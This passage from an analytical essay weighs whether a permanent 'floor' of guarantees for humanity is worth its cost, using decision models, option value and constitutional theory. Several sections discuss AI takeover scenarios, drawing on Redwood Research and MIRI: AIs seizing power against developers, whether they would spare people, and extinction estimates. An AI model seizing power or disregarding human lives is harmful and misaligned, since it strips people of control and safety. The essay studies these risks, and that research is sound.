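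The break-even chance depends enormously on one's moral view. The table still uses the 20% chance of a bad future. In the last two rows, the floor is the earlier reserve of a trillionth of all resources.

| Case | Rescued in a bad future | Lost in a good future | Enforcement cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 1.1% |
| Low limit on humanity's contribution | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.001 | about 80% |
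| Linear view | 10⁻¹² | 0.8 | none | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

If value has a low upper limit, the floor is worth having even if nearly every good future would breach it. If value instead grows in proportion to resources, the reserve saves so little that a ten-hour delay in settling space would cancel the benefit. The floor is then worth having only if the redundancy argument is almost exactly true, or if the floor does something more valuable than reserve resources.

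### Is it cheap to keep people alive?

The best evidence for the argument is that even agents who care very little about people could look after them with a tiny share of their resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers what would happen if AI systems seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. If the AIs had no reason to spare people, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But keeping everyone physically alive would probably slow that growth by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people alive only as uploads, digital emulations of their brains, might take about a trillionth.

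Redwood Research puts the chance that such AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%. They might care a little themselves, or expect a reward from someone else who cares, such as an alien civilisation. If they do have a slight motive, Redwood Research gives a 20% chance that it isn't enough. An AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree on a pause. An AI might also neglect to keep people alive, as human organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities, even those that need few resources. And a slight motive wouldn't stop an AI that found killing people useful for taking over. Altogether, Redwood Research estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would on average kill about half of everyone alive.

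These are rough guesses, and a commenter on the notes gives only a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care at all. In the commenter's example of slight caring, an AI loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it gives to people. It would give people no more than they needed to survive, but the commenter thinks it would slow its growth to spare them.

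Slight concern probably protects people only if the AI's other wants level off, or if its concern for people is large when measured in stars. This AI values 8 billion lives as much as 8 million stars. If the reachable universe has 10²² stars, delay puts almost 60,000 of them out of reach every second, so the AI would wait little more than two minutes to save those lives. A billionth of all resources is a small share, but it amounts to 10 trillion stars, which is a lot to give up for an agent that always wants more.

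*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against inferring that an AI would spare Earth because doing so would take few of its resources. If an AI left a gap in a shell of solar collectors so that sunlight could reach Earth, it would give up only the tiny share of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't hand $77 to anyone who asks. If he did give someone $77, his wanting to would explain the gift far better than his fortune would. MIRI adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do it even in a much smaller solar system.

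Futures run by people seem more likely to keep to the floor voluntarily. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* argues that under even a vaguely democratic system, most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, and many would want children. The commenter therefore expects only something like a fanatical dictatorship to dismantle the Sun.

However, a future can meet the floor without being good. *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline* predicts that AIs with a slight regard for humanity would give people excellent lives on a sliver of the available resources and keep nearly everything else. That future would meet a guarantee of resources for the living, yet on a linear view it could have lost almost all its potential value.

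### Would people come to agree on what is best?

If most people eventually worked out what makes a future good and acted on it, they would presumably look after one another without a permanent rule. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, calls such agreement widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It requires people to reach the correct moral view and to want to do whatever is best, even if that differs from the causes they started with. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely even under fairly good conditions.

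People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things help with almost any aim, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who values only pleasure might then design a life of unchanging bliss. That life would contain hardly any preferences, so it could seem empty to someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what one wants.

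Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but not after 100 miles.

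Past moral progress is only weak evidence of more to come. Groups that suffered discrimination won rights partly by organising and protesting, which chickens can't do. Future people could design digital servants that never complain, so the victims of the worst wrongs might be unable to object.

Advice from superintelligent AI might not help much either. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their views, and people may choose AI advisers the same way. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, only 6% of the roughly $800 billion they could earn from their fortunes.

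Moral reflection may also fail to lead people to the same goals. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there aren't, there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

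These are good reasons to doubt that people will converge on a near-best future, but a floor requires much less agreement. People who disagree about the best use of a galaxy can still agree that their neighbours shouldn't starve. The doubts therefore only slightly weaken the claim that good human-run futures would provide for the living. They are a bigger problem for the claim that such futures would ban minds built to suffer, because the ban would protect beings that may have no say and about whom many people have no settled view.

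### Trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade, which could work even if only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, came to hold the correct view and wanted to act on it. They compare this minority to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector can acquire most of them with a small part of the world's wealth, because the owners would rather have the money. Similarly, a few people who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well. Superintelligent AI could find such deals and write contracts that nobody could break.

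Trade should protect much of what a floor guarantees, because people who want good lives on Earth hardly compete with people who want to fill distant galaxies. Forethought imagines one group turning the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians take the other galaxies. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests a similar deal, in which current human values govern nearby space and distant regions go to whatever has the most value.

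*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives numbers for this kind of compromise, using the example of "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. If they received 99.99% of all resources and humans received 0.01%, a total utilitarian would find the result about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might still be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything.

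Trade works less well between linear views, since each may have its own best use for every star. Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay gives the example of two people who care most about worship but follow different gods. Each could gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other. Partly for this reason, MacAskill is only moderately hopeful. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in the essay raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

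If no future is worse than extinction, an average value of 0.05 to 0.1 means that the chance of a mostly great future, worth more than 0.5, is at most 10% to 20%. If that chance is 10%, then with the first example's break-even chance of 1.1%, the floor could exclude about one in nine mostly great futures and still break even. This requirement is much looser than the redundancy argument's claim that the floor excludes none.

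Threats could undo much of what trade achieves. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. People with good moral views may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do. In a reply to a reader, Forethought's newsletter adds that blackmail could persist even if there are objective moral facts, because many people might not act on them.

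Small amounts of suffering could cancel much of a future's value. MacAskill estimates in draft work that suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If value is linear, the weight is 10, and carried-out threats use 5% of all resources, the suffering cancels 50% of the achievable value and the diverted resources account for another 5%, which leaves 45%. If threats use about 9% of resources, no value is left.

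If people can prevent such threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to produce a mostly great future on every type of view except linear ones. If they can't, a mostly great future looks likely only on a bounded view that counts good and bad jointly and doesn't give the bad much extra weight. A ban on minds built to suffer would remove some of the worst threats, so this part of the floor may be far from redundant. But Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

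### Good futures that breach the floor

On some views, the best future has no humans in it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that, on a simple utilitarian view, people ought to give everything to super-beneficiaries once they exist, and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people dismiss futures run by AIs with their own aims because they picture something like a machine that only makes paperclips. Dan Faggella's related idea of a "worthy successor", which came up in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, is a mind so valuable that people should be glad to let it take over from them.

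On such views, a floor that reserves resources for humans would rule out the best future. But if humans can live well on 0.01% of resources, the next best future is almost as good, and the loss is 0.0001 instead of 0.8. With the other numbers in the first example unchanged, the floor would be worth having even if it were certain to exclude the best future. The gap in value between an excluded future and the best permitted one can therefore matter more than how often good futures breach the floor.

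Other good futures would breach the wording of a floor without breaching its purpose. Redwood Research doesn't count it as extinction if people freely choose, with full information, to turn themselves into very inhuman beings. A rule that biological humans must always exist would forbid everyone from making that choice. Yet it might permit a far worse outcome, described in the discussion of *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, in which an AI lets everyone die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Drafters could avoid both problems by protecting each living person and allowing informed consent, but they would then have to decide what counts as consent when an AI can out-argue anyone.

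The loss could be much greater if the floor requires humans to stay in charge. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that are wise, well tested and willing to revise their moral views. They guess that a compromise among reasonable moral theories would be worth less than 10% of the best outcome, and that a world with no such guidance would be worth less than 10% of the compromise. If so, a permanent rule that kept humans in charge could keep the future below 1% of its potential value. These guesses are very uncertain and depend on reflective AIs finding the right answers. The proposal might still be compatible with a cap on any single actor's power, because one way to carry it out is to give political rights to many digital minds, which would gradually outnumber humans.

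### Would bad actors obey?

A floor that good futures always meet forecloses little value, but it is useful only if whoever controls a bad future would obey it. In the first example, they always obey. If they obeyed in only one bad future in ten, the floor would save 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, which equals the value lost to enforcement. The floor would then have no net benefit, even if it never excluded a good future.

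An AI that holds all the power and cares nothing for people has no reason to honour a promise to them, and neither does a dictator who enjoys cruelty. Someone who cares a great deal will look after people without a rule. So a guarantee would matter mainly for agents who care a little but might fail to act on it. On Redwood Research's rough numbers, such agents would account for about 17% of AI takeovers (20% of 85%). An early agreement could help AIs that are racing each other, because sparing people would not put any of them behind if their rivals had to do the same. It could also make someone responsible for a priority that would otherwise be neglected. It would do little to restrain an AI too impatient to wait.

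This middle group may be small. A commenter on *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline* thinks humanity would die out if AIs valued people slightly less than the scenario assumes, and that AIs would give people a real share of power if they valued them slightly more.

Stronger enforcement could make more bad actors comply, but the enforcer would have to be in place before they gained power, so it would also exist in good futures. In the example, raising compliance from 10% to 90% would rescue another 0.008 of value. If the future is otherwise worth 0.1, the stronger enforcer is worthwhile only if it adds less than eight percentage points to the chance of ruining that future.

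*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to stop one side from later trampling the other. One approach it suggests is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. The floor would then last because the most powerful agents wanted it to, but their makers would have to give them the right wants before handing over power.

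## How could a thin rule shut out most of the achievable value?

A rule that reserves no stars and delays no ships can still foreclose most of the future's value if it forbids something a very good future needs. This could happen if a good future has to get many things right at once, because the losses from separate rules would then multiply. It could also happen if a few uses of matter and energy are far better than the rest and a rule happens to ban them.

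### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A world of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the best future, because it scores badly on diversity. In one of their examples, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because of the one low score.

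In one toy model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A perfect future is worth 1. The average future is worth (½)⁵, or about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

Suppose a permanent rule caps one factor at 0.9. The best possible future loses 10% of its value. The average value across futures falls by only 1%, because the factor would have stayed below 0.9 in nine futures out of ten without the rule. The 99.9th-percentile future loses a little over 2%. In general, a cap at *c* reduces the best possible value by 1 − *c* and the average by (1 − *c*)². The table shows how much value remains after one such rule, and after ten rules that each cap a different factor.

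| Cap on each factor | Best possible, one rule | Average, one rule | Best possible, ten rules | Average, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.99% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 35% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 0.1% | 6% |

The number of rules matters less than the number of different factors they limit. Ten rules that all cap the same factor at 0.9 lower the value of the best possible future by only 10%, while three rules that each cap a different factor at 0.9 lower it by 27%.

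These losses are permanent because capping ten factors lowers the maximum value a future can reach. Slower growth only means that an economy reaches the same limits a little later. Restrictions therefore compound much more clearly across rules than over time.

A permanent cut to one factor can outweigh a gain in safety. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, describes a hypothetical world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from engineered diseases. The government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase control over citizens, which would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. If a future with neither extinction nor this loss is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it.

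But a floor is also supposed to prevent very bad outcomes. Suppose each rule keeps its factor between 0.1 and 0.9. The average of each factor is then still 0.5, so ten such rules reduce the best possible future to 35% of its value without changing the future's average value. Whether the rules are worthwhile depends on how likely people are to reach the top of the range without them.

### Would the factors rise together?

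The model assumes that the factors are independent, so a society that is excellent on one is no more likely to be excellent on another. In practice, wise institutions or good AI advisers might improve all of them at once. In the discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, Moorhouse notes that correlation between the factors can greatly raise expected value even if no factor's average improves. If all five always had the same value, the average future would be worth one sixth instead of one thirty-second.

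Caps also remove more value when the factors are correlated. Capping each of ten factors at 0.9 reduces the average value of the future to 90% of its uncapped level if the factors are independent, but to 70% if they always have the same value. In the second case, a future that loses value under one cap loses it under all ten, and those futures contribute most to the average.

Shulman raises a related objection in the same discussion. If value depends on many independent factors, people who fix one of them will still get many others wrong, and the future will still fall far short of its potential. Shulman concludes that most of the value at stake is in worlds where people systematically get things right. MacAskill agrees if there are 100 factors, but is less sure if there are five. With 100 independent factors, the average future in the toy model is worth only 8 × 10⁻³¹, so having or lacking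 a floor would make little absolute difference. A floor would do most of its damage in worlds where people would otherwise get nearly everything right.

The factors may not multiply. If value were the average of ten factors, capping all ten at 0.9 would reduce the value of the best possible future by only 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication mainly with analogies. Wealth, for example, roughly follows the pattern that a product of many factors would produce. They also suggest that if someone's life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression, their wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to the happiest person's. That is a large loss, but much smaller than in the six-factor example, where one bad score destroys almost all the value.

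### How uneven is the value of different uses?

A rule could do even more damage if a few uses of resources are far better than all the others. In the earlier example, banning a great future with a probability of 1% reduced expected value by only about 4%, because the modest alternative was worth 0.2. If the modest future is worth only 0.001, the same ban reduces expected value by 91%, because most of that value came from the future it removed. A cap on one factor mainly hurts the best futures, but this ban also greatly reduces the average.

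A distribution of values has a fat tail if extreme values are common enough to account for much of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey of intense experiences by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), reported in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. They asked 97 people online to recall their two most pleasurable experiences and say how many times more intense the first was than the second, then asked the same about pain. The median answer was two for both. Six or seven doublings would span a hundredfold range, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that human pleasure and pain each span at least that much.

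They also simulated people who remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The answers fitted a fat-tailed distribution better than a normal one in every case. But they call the survey a pilot and its support tentative. Respondents may exaggerate, misremember or find it hard to put numbers on feelings. And the survey compares the intensity of human experiences, whereas the argument depends on how much value different kinds of mind could produce from the same energy.

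Health programmes differ much more in cost-effectiveness. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) reports Ord's review of about 100 health programmes in developing countries, which compared the years of illness each prevented per dollar. The best was about 50 times as cost-effective as the median and 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) also reports that the least effective HIV/AIDS programme achieved less than 0.1% as much as the most effective.

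These figures compare different ways of reaching one goal, whereas a floor might rule out certain goals altogether. The loss from banning the single best option depends on the best option that remains, so the figures don't imply that such a ban would be a disaster. In a typical set of 100 programmes with this spread, the second best is a little over half as good as the best. A ban would have to cover nearly the whole top half to bring the best remaining programme down to the median. Similarly, if the best kind of experience is twice as intense as the next, banning it leaves something half as intense. A ban removes nearly all the value only if it covers a whole class of uses and everything outside that class is far worse.

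*Beyond Existential Risk* tests a stronger claim, that the best uses of resources are on average more than 1,000 times as valuable as the other good uses people are likely to choose. It argues that this doesn't follow just because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, since people don't arrange matter at random.

Evidence from perception points the other way. The loudness people hear rises roughly with the logarithm of a sound's physical intensity, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works similarly. Even so, different kinds of experience could differ hugely in value. Holding a newborn may be vastly better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

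*Beyond Existential Risk* also offers a choice between two options. One guarantees ten years as good as the best moments of your life. The other gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years with no net wellbeing. The guarantee seems better, or at least not clearly worse, which suggests that the best possible experience is less than 1,000 times as good as the best people have now. The paper adds that people may be unable to imagine the alternative, and it takes no position on the stronger claim.

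Fat tails matter less on a view with a low upper limit on value, because people could make up for a banned use by devoting more stars to the next best one. On a linear view, they have no stars to spare.

### Bans that nobody regrets

Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a liberal society that bans the most valuable goods shows how such a loss could last. People might ban a good because they feared it would undermine social order. They could also engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that everyone was content with what remained and nobody complained about the ban.

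Drug laws differ between countries, so when one country makes a mistake, others can still choose differently. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that different groups may similarly control different parts of space. If a tenth of all resources went to people who found the best use for them, the future would be worth at least 0.1 on a linear view, provided nobody used the rest for harm. A universal floor that banned the best use would remove this protection, because it would also bind the groups that had found that use.

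### Altered minds, biological majorities and digital votes

A ban on altering human minds would appeal to people who fear implants that make their users obedient. But under hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter for wellbeing, the ban could be a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that evolution didn't optimise people for happiness. A predator can end someone's chance of having descendants within minutes, but nothing that happens in minutes can improve that chance as much. That may be why terrible pain is much easier to cause than rapturous joy. Redesigned minds might feel joy as intense as the worst pain, but the ban would prevent the redesign.

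If such minds were 1,000 times as valuable as ordinary ones, a ban that covered every human-derived mind, including uploads, could limit those minds to 0.1% of the value they could otherwise achieve. But total utilitarians would lose little from a narrower ban that left people free to create new digital minds, which could use almost all the stars. That ban would matter much more to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, since it might deny those people the best lives they could have.

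Other people would consider leaving out the ban a catastrophe. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future without recognisably human values might seem empty even if nobody in it did anything wrong. People who value knowledge, friendship and autonomy for their own sake would also object if everyone turned themselves into blissful machines without any of these.

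Suppose instead that the floor required most minds to be biological. Bostrom's estimates for the Virgo Supercluster allow 10³⁸ digital minds at a time, but only 10²³ biological humans. Digital minds could not outnumber biological ones, so the total would stay below 2 × 10²³. If every mind counts equally, then by a total utilitarian's count the rule would lose all but two parts in 10¹⁵ of the achievable value, even though it reserves no resources for anyone. If the rule instead required biological beings to control most resources, up to half could still go to digital minds, and little more than half of the achievable value would be lost.

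The same rule could protect nearly all the achievable value if digital minds are not conscious, because a universe full of them would then contain no experience. It would also appeal to people with a critical-level view, which counts a life as an improvement only if its total wellbeing exceeds some positive level. On that view, creating a vast number of happy digital minds and switching each one off after a single task could make the world worse.

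A rule giving every digital mind an equal vote could settle who controls the future, even though it doesn't sound restrictive. If one digital mind and its copies doubled in number every month, they would outnumber today's 8 billion people within 33 months. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that digital minds could soon control most of society this way. On the view that human values have special importance, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost.

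Refusing votes to digital minds could be just as bad for the minds themselves. If the law treated them as software, their owners could do what they liked with them. Even if the minds didn't suffer, they might be far worse off than they could have been. On a total view, this could lose most of the value of the future, because digital minds would probably make up most of the population.

### Narrower clauses and missing clauses

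Careful wording can reduce these dangers. Drafters could ban implants that give one person control over another without banning every change to a human mind. They could let digital minds vote but make copies share a vote, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest. If each of ten clauses has an independent 1% chance of banning nearly everything valuable, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. If narrower wording reduces each risk to 0.01%, the total falls to about 0.1%. But a narrow ban is easier to evade, since someone might gain the same control through drugs or persuasion.

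Leaving a clause out can also be risky. Forethought's essay argues that on many of these questions, no option guarantees a great future on most reasonable moral views. Some environmentalists would want most of the reachable universe to stay a nature reserve forever, while people who think flourishing lives are better than barren rock would see that as losing nearly everything. If the floor has no rule on settlement, whoever arrives first decides. The essay also warns that a society could become so afraid of moral error that its caution stifles the openness it needs to make progress.

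Leaving an issue out of the floor does the least damage when different groups can make different choices about it. If the floor has no rule on altering minds, some communities can allow it and others can forbid it, and each can learn from the results. Voting is harder to leave open, because any government that includes digital minds has to decide how many votes they get. If the floor has no rule on this, the first electorate will decide, and it may consist entirely of humans or already include a billion copies of one mind.

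## What is lost by binding future people whose values may be better than ours?

A badly worded clause would do little lasting harm if later generations could correct it. Under a permanent floor, they couldn't use what they learned about its flaws to fix it. Economists have known how to value this kind of loss since 1974, when they worked out how to do it for forests and other wild land.

### Option value

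Suppose the owner of a forest can keep it or clear it for farming, and nobody yet knows how valuable its plants and animals will turn out to be. An owner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, but nobody can bring it back once it is cleared. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this kind of uncertainty is often a reason for restraint, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. In their view, anyone weighing an irreversible choice should count against it the lost chance to act on what people learn later.

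That cost is the option value of waiting. If *A* and *B* are the payoffs of the two choices, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in effect as

option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]).

The value of waiting is the difference between what people get on average if they learn the payoffs before choosing and what they get on average if they have to choose now. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on anyone's dislike of risk. It is zero if people learn nothing by waiting, or if they can no longer act on what they learn. So a permanent rule also removes much of the practical reason to find out whether it is right.

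The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for the forest. Keeping it in both periods yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while keeping it for one period and then clearing it yields 140. If both outcomes are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Keeping it for now and deciding later is worth 230, because the owner can clear the forest if it doesn't prove valuable.

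Later people cannot lift a permanent ban, just as they cannot undo the promise to keep the forest forever. A ban they can lift gives the same protection until they lift it, so it is worth at least as much if they lift it only when they should. Most of the disagreement about binding future people is about whether they would lift bans only when they should.

### When is it better to wait?

Suppose a proposed rule is worth 10 if it is right and −30 if it is wrong, having no rule is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance that the rule is wrong. Adopting it permanently today is worth

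0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If people waited until they knew for certain whether the rule was right, they would adopt it only if it was, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The option value of waiting is therefore 6, which equals the expected harm from a wrong rule.

Waiting is risky because someone might seize power in the meantime and make the rule impossible to adopt. If *q* is the chance that people can still adopt it later, waiting is worth 8*q*. That is more than 2 when *q* is above 25%, so waiting can be better even if people will probably lose their chance to adopt the rule.

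The result changes if the rule is safer. With a 1% chance of being wrong, adopting it now is worth 9.6 and deciding with full knowledge is worth 9.9, so waiting is better only if *q* is above 97%. But the size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. With the same 1% chance of a loss of 1,000, adopting the rule now would be worth −0.1.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but neither can the chance to prevent warming that happens during the delay. In the original example, suppose whoever blocks the rule also causes a further loss of 10. Waiting is then worth 8*q* − 10(1 − *q*), and *q* has to be above two thirds for waiting to be the better choice.

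Economists have found option value hard to measure. According to the OECD chapter, one study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price of committing immediately, without another year to learn, came to more than 75% of what people would pay for the clean-up.

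### What if later people are only partly right?

Nobody will ever be certain about most moral questions. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, treat learning as a signal that can be more or less informative. In the example, suppose later people judge the rule correctly with probability *a*, whether it is right or wrong, and adopt it if their verdict is favourable. Waiting is then worth

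8*a* − 6(1 − *a*) = 14*a* − 6,

provided they can still adopt the rule.

| Accuracy of the later verdict | Value of waiting | Chance of still being able to adopt the rule that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | above 25% |
| 90% | 6.6 | above 30% |
| 80% | 5.2 | above 38% |
| 70% | 3.8 | above 53% |
| 60% | 2.4 | above 83% |
| 57% | 2 | never |

If later people's verdicts are at most 57% accurate, an unfavourable one isn't enough to justify rejecting the rule, because the chance that the rule is wrong would still be no more than about 25%, the point at which adopting it breaks even. Later people who knew how unreliable they were would adopt the rule anyway and gain nothing from the delay. If they trusted their verdict regardless, they would do worse than we would by binding them. Waiting would then be worth 1 at 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, and below 43% it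 would be worse than never having the rule.

In this example, waiting makes sense even if later people are no wiser than we are. They need to be right only a little more often than a coin toss, because they are checking a rule that we already think is probably good. Binding them now is justified only if there is a serious risk that the chance to do so will disappear, or a reason to think their judgement will be very poor.

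A floor can also be more or less strict. Narain and colleagues study choices of degree like this and find that people who expect to learn more should usually start closer to the option that leaves the most room to adjust. Earlier economists had found exceptions, but Narain and colleagues argue that the genuine ones are unusual and probably unimportant in practice.

If people can later lower an amount but never raise it, starting with the highest amount leaves them the most room to adjust. Guarantees may be like this, because once one group controls everything, nobody else can add a limit on its power. In that case, starting with a fairly strict floor and letting later generations loosen it would leave them more room to adjust than starting with a minimal one.

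### The case for keeping the future open

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that a small group may have to use powerful AI to stop anyone from destroying the world, but shouldn't decide what the future looks like. He says that once the group has ended the immediate danger, it should hand the larger questions to some healthy process that allows moral growth. Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their own morals 2,000 years ago, and thinks it would be just as tragic for a modern society to do so.

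Soares expects the handover to go fairly well. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people can take as long as they need, and most would do worse by their own standards if they fixed their present views forever. The plan's weak point is that it relies on the group to give up its power. Soares thinks anyone competent and sensible enough to get that far would probably want to do so, but the plan offers little protection if he is wrong.

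MacAskill also wants to leave the big questions open, but prefers to spread power widely from the start. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that society should aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which it can reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will help. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to work out what a flourishing society would be.

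MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias look terrible to later generations, and ours probably would too. People who prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time avoid that mistake, but they have no way to rank problems that all arrive at once. They might rush to develop AI because it could cure diseases, and give too little weight to the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

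MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, gains from trade, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. It also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, but with enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Even a society designed for openness therefore has to bind people to some extent.

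In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compares this to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, where about 40 people spent three months agreeing mainly on procedures. The procedures they locked in left room for experiment, free debate and change. Giving one family absolute power would have locked in far more.

Some clauses of a minimal floor protect people's ability to change their minds, while others settle moral questions that people might want to think about for longer. A cap on power mostly protects that ability. So does a guarantee of resources, because people who depend on a ruler for food and shelter can't safely argue with that ruler. Bans on altering human minds and on creating minds built to suffer settle moral questions. The second ban may still be worth making permanent, since future people with no such limits would be free to torture. But the case for it depends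 on being confident that it is right and that its wording doesn't cover too much.

### The case for binding later generations

Values can stop improving as well as get worse. In the same interview, MacAskill suggests that devout believers or committed ideologues may want to protect their views from challenge. With future technology, they could filter everything they hear, or alter their own minds so they never consider an alternative. Their descendants might know far more science than we do and still be worse judges of a moral rule.

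Some people argue that humanity should keep going even if its future might be terrible, because it could choose to die out later but could never undo its extinction. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that people in a terrible world probably couldn't or wouldn't make that choice, because if they were able to reflect carefully and act together, the world wouldn't have become so bad. The same reply applies to guarantees, since the option to add a cap on power later is worth least to people who already live under a dictator.

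People sometimes bind themselves for similar reasons. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song, which lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. As the political theorist Jon Elster explains in *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), many writers think societies use constitutions in the same way, to limit themselves because they can predict that they will be tempted to act unwisely. Elster quotes Spinoza's example of the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws.

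Elster's definition, as Verbeek (2007) sets it out, is that people bind themselves when they do something now that reduces their later options. Self-binding therefore always gives something up, although it may protect something more important. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution written two centuries ago should have so much power today, and why a minority should be able to block changes to it. Holmes answers that inherited rules can protect the procedures people need to govern themselves. A generation that inherits secure elections can argue about policy without first settling who may vote and who counts the ballots.

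*Ulysses Rebound* discusses two standard objections to this view of constitutions: people who bind themselves can usually release themselves too, and a constitution mainly binds other people, who never agreed to it. If AI systems could enforce a rule indefinitely, they would answer the first objection but make the second much more serious. Unlike future people bound by such a rule, Ulysses chose the ropes, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens.

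Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, since the man tied to the mast is also their captain. The traditional answer, which Elster (2003) examines in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, is that a commitment is a decision made calmly to prevent decisions made in the heat of the moment. But people who draft a floor just before AGI arrives may be frightened, rushed and competing with each other, while their descendants may be safe and calm. In that case, the traditional answer would support trusting the descendants on most questions, and the drafters only where they can predict a temptation, such as the chance for someone to take total power.

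### Agreements that have to come early

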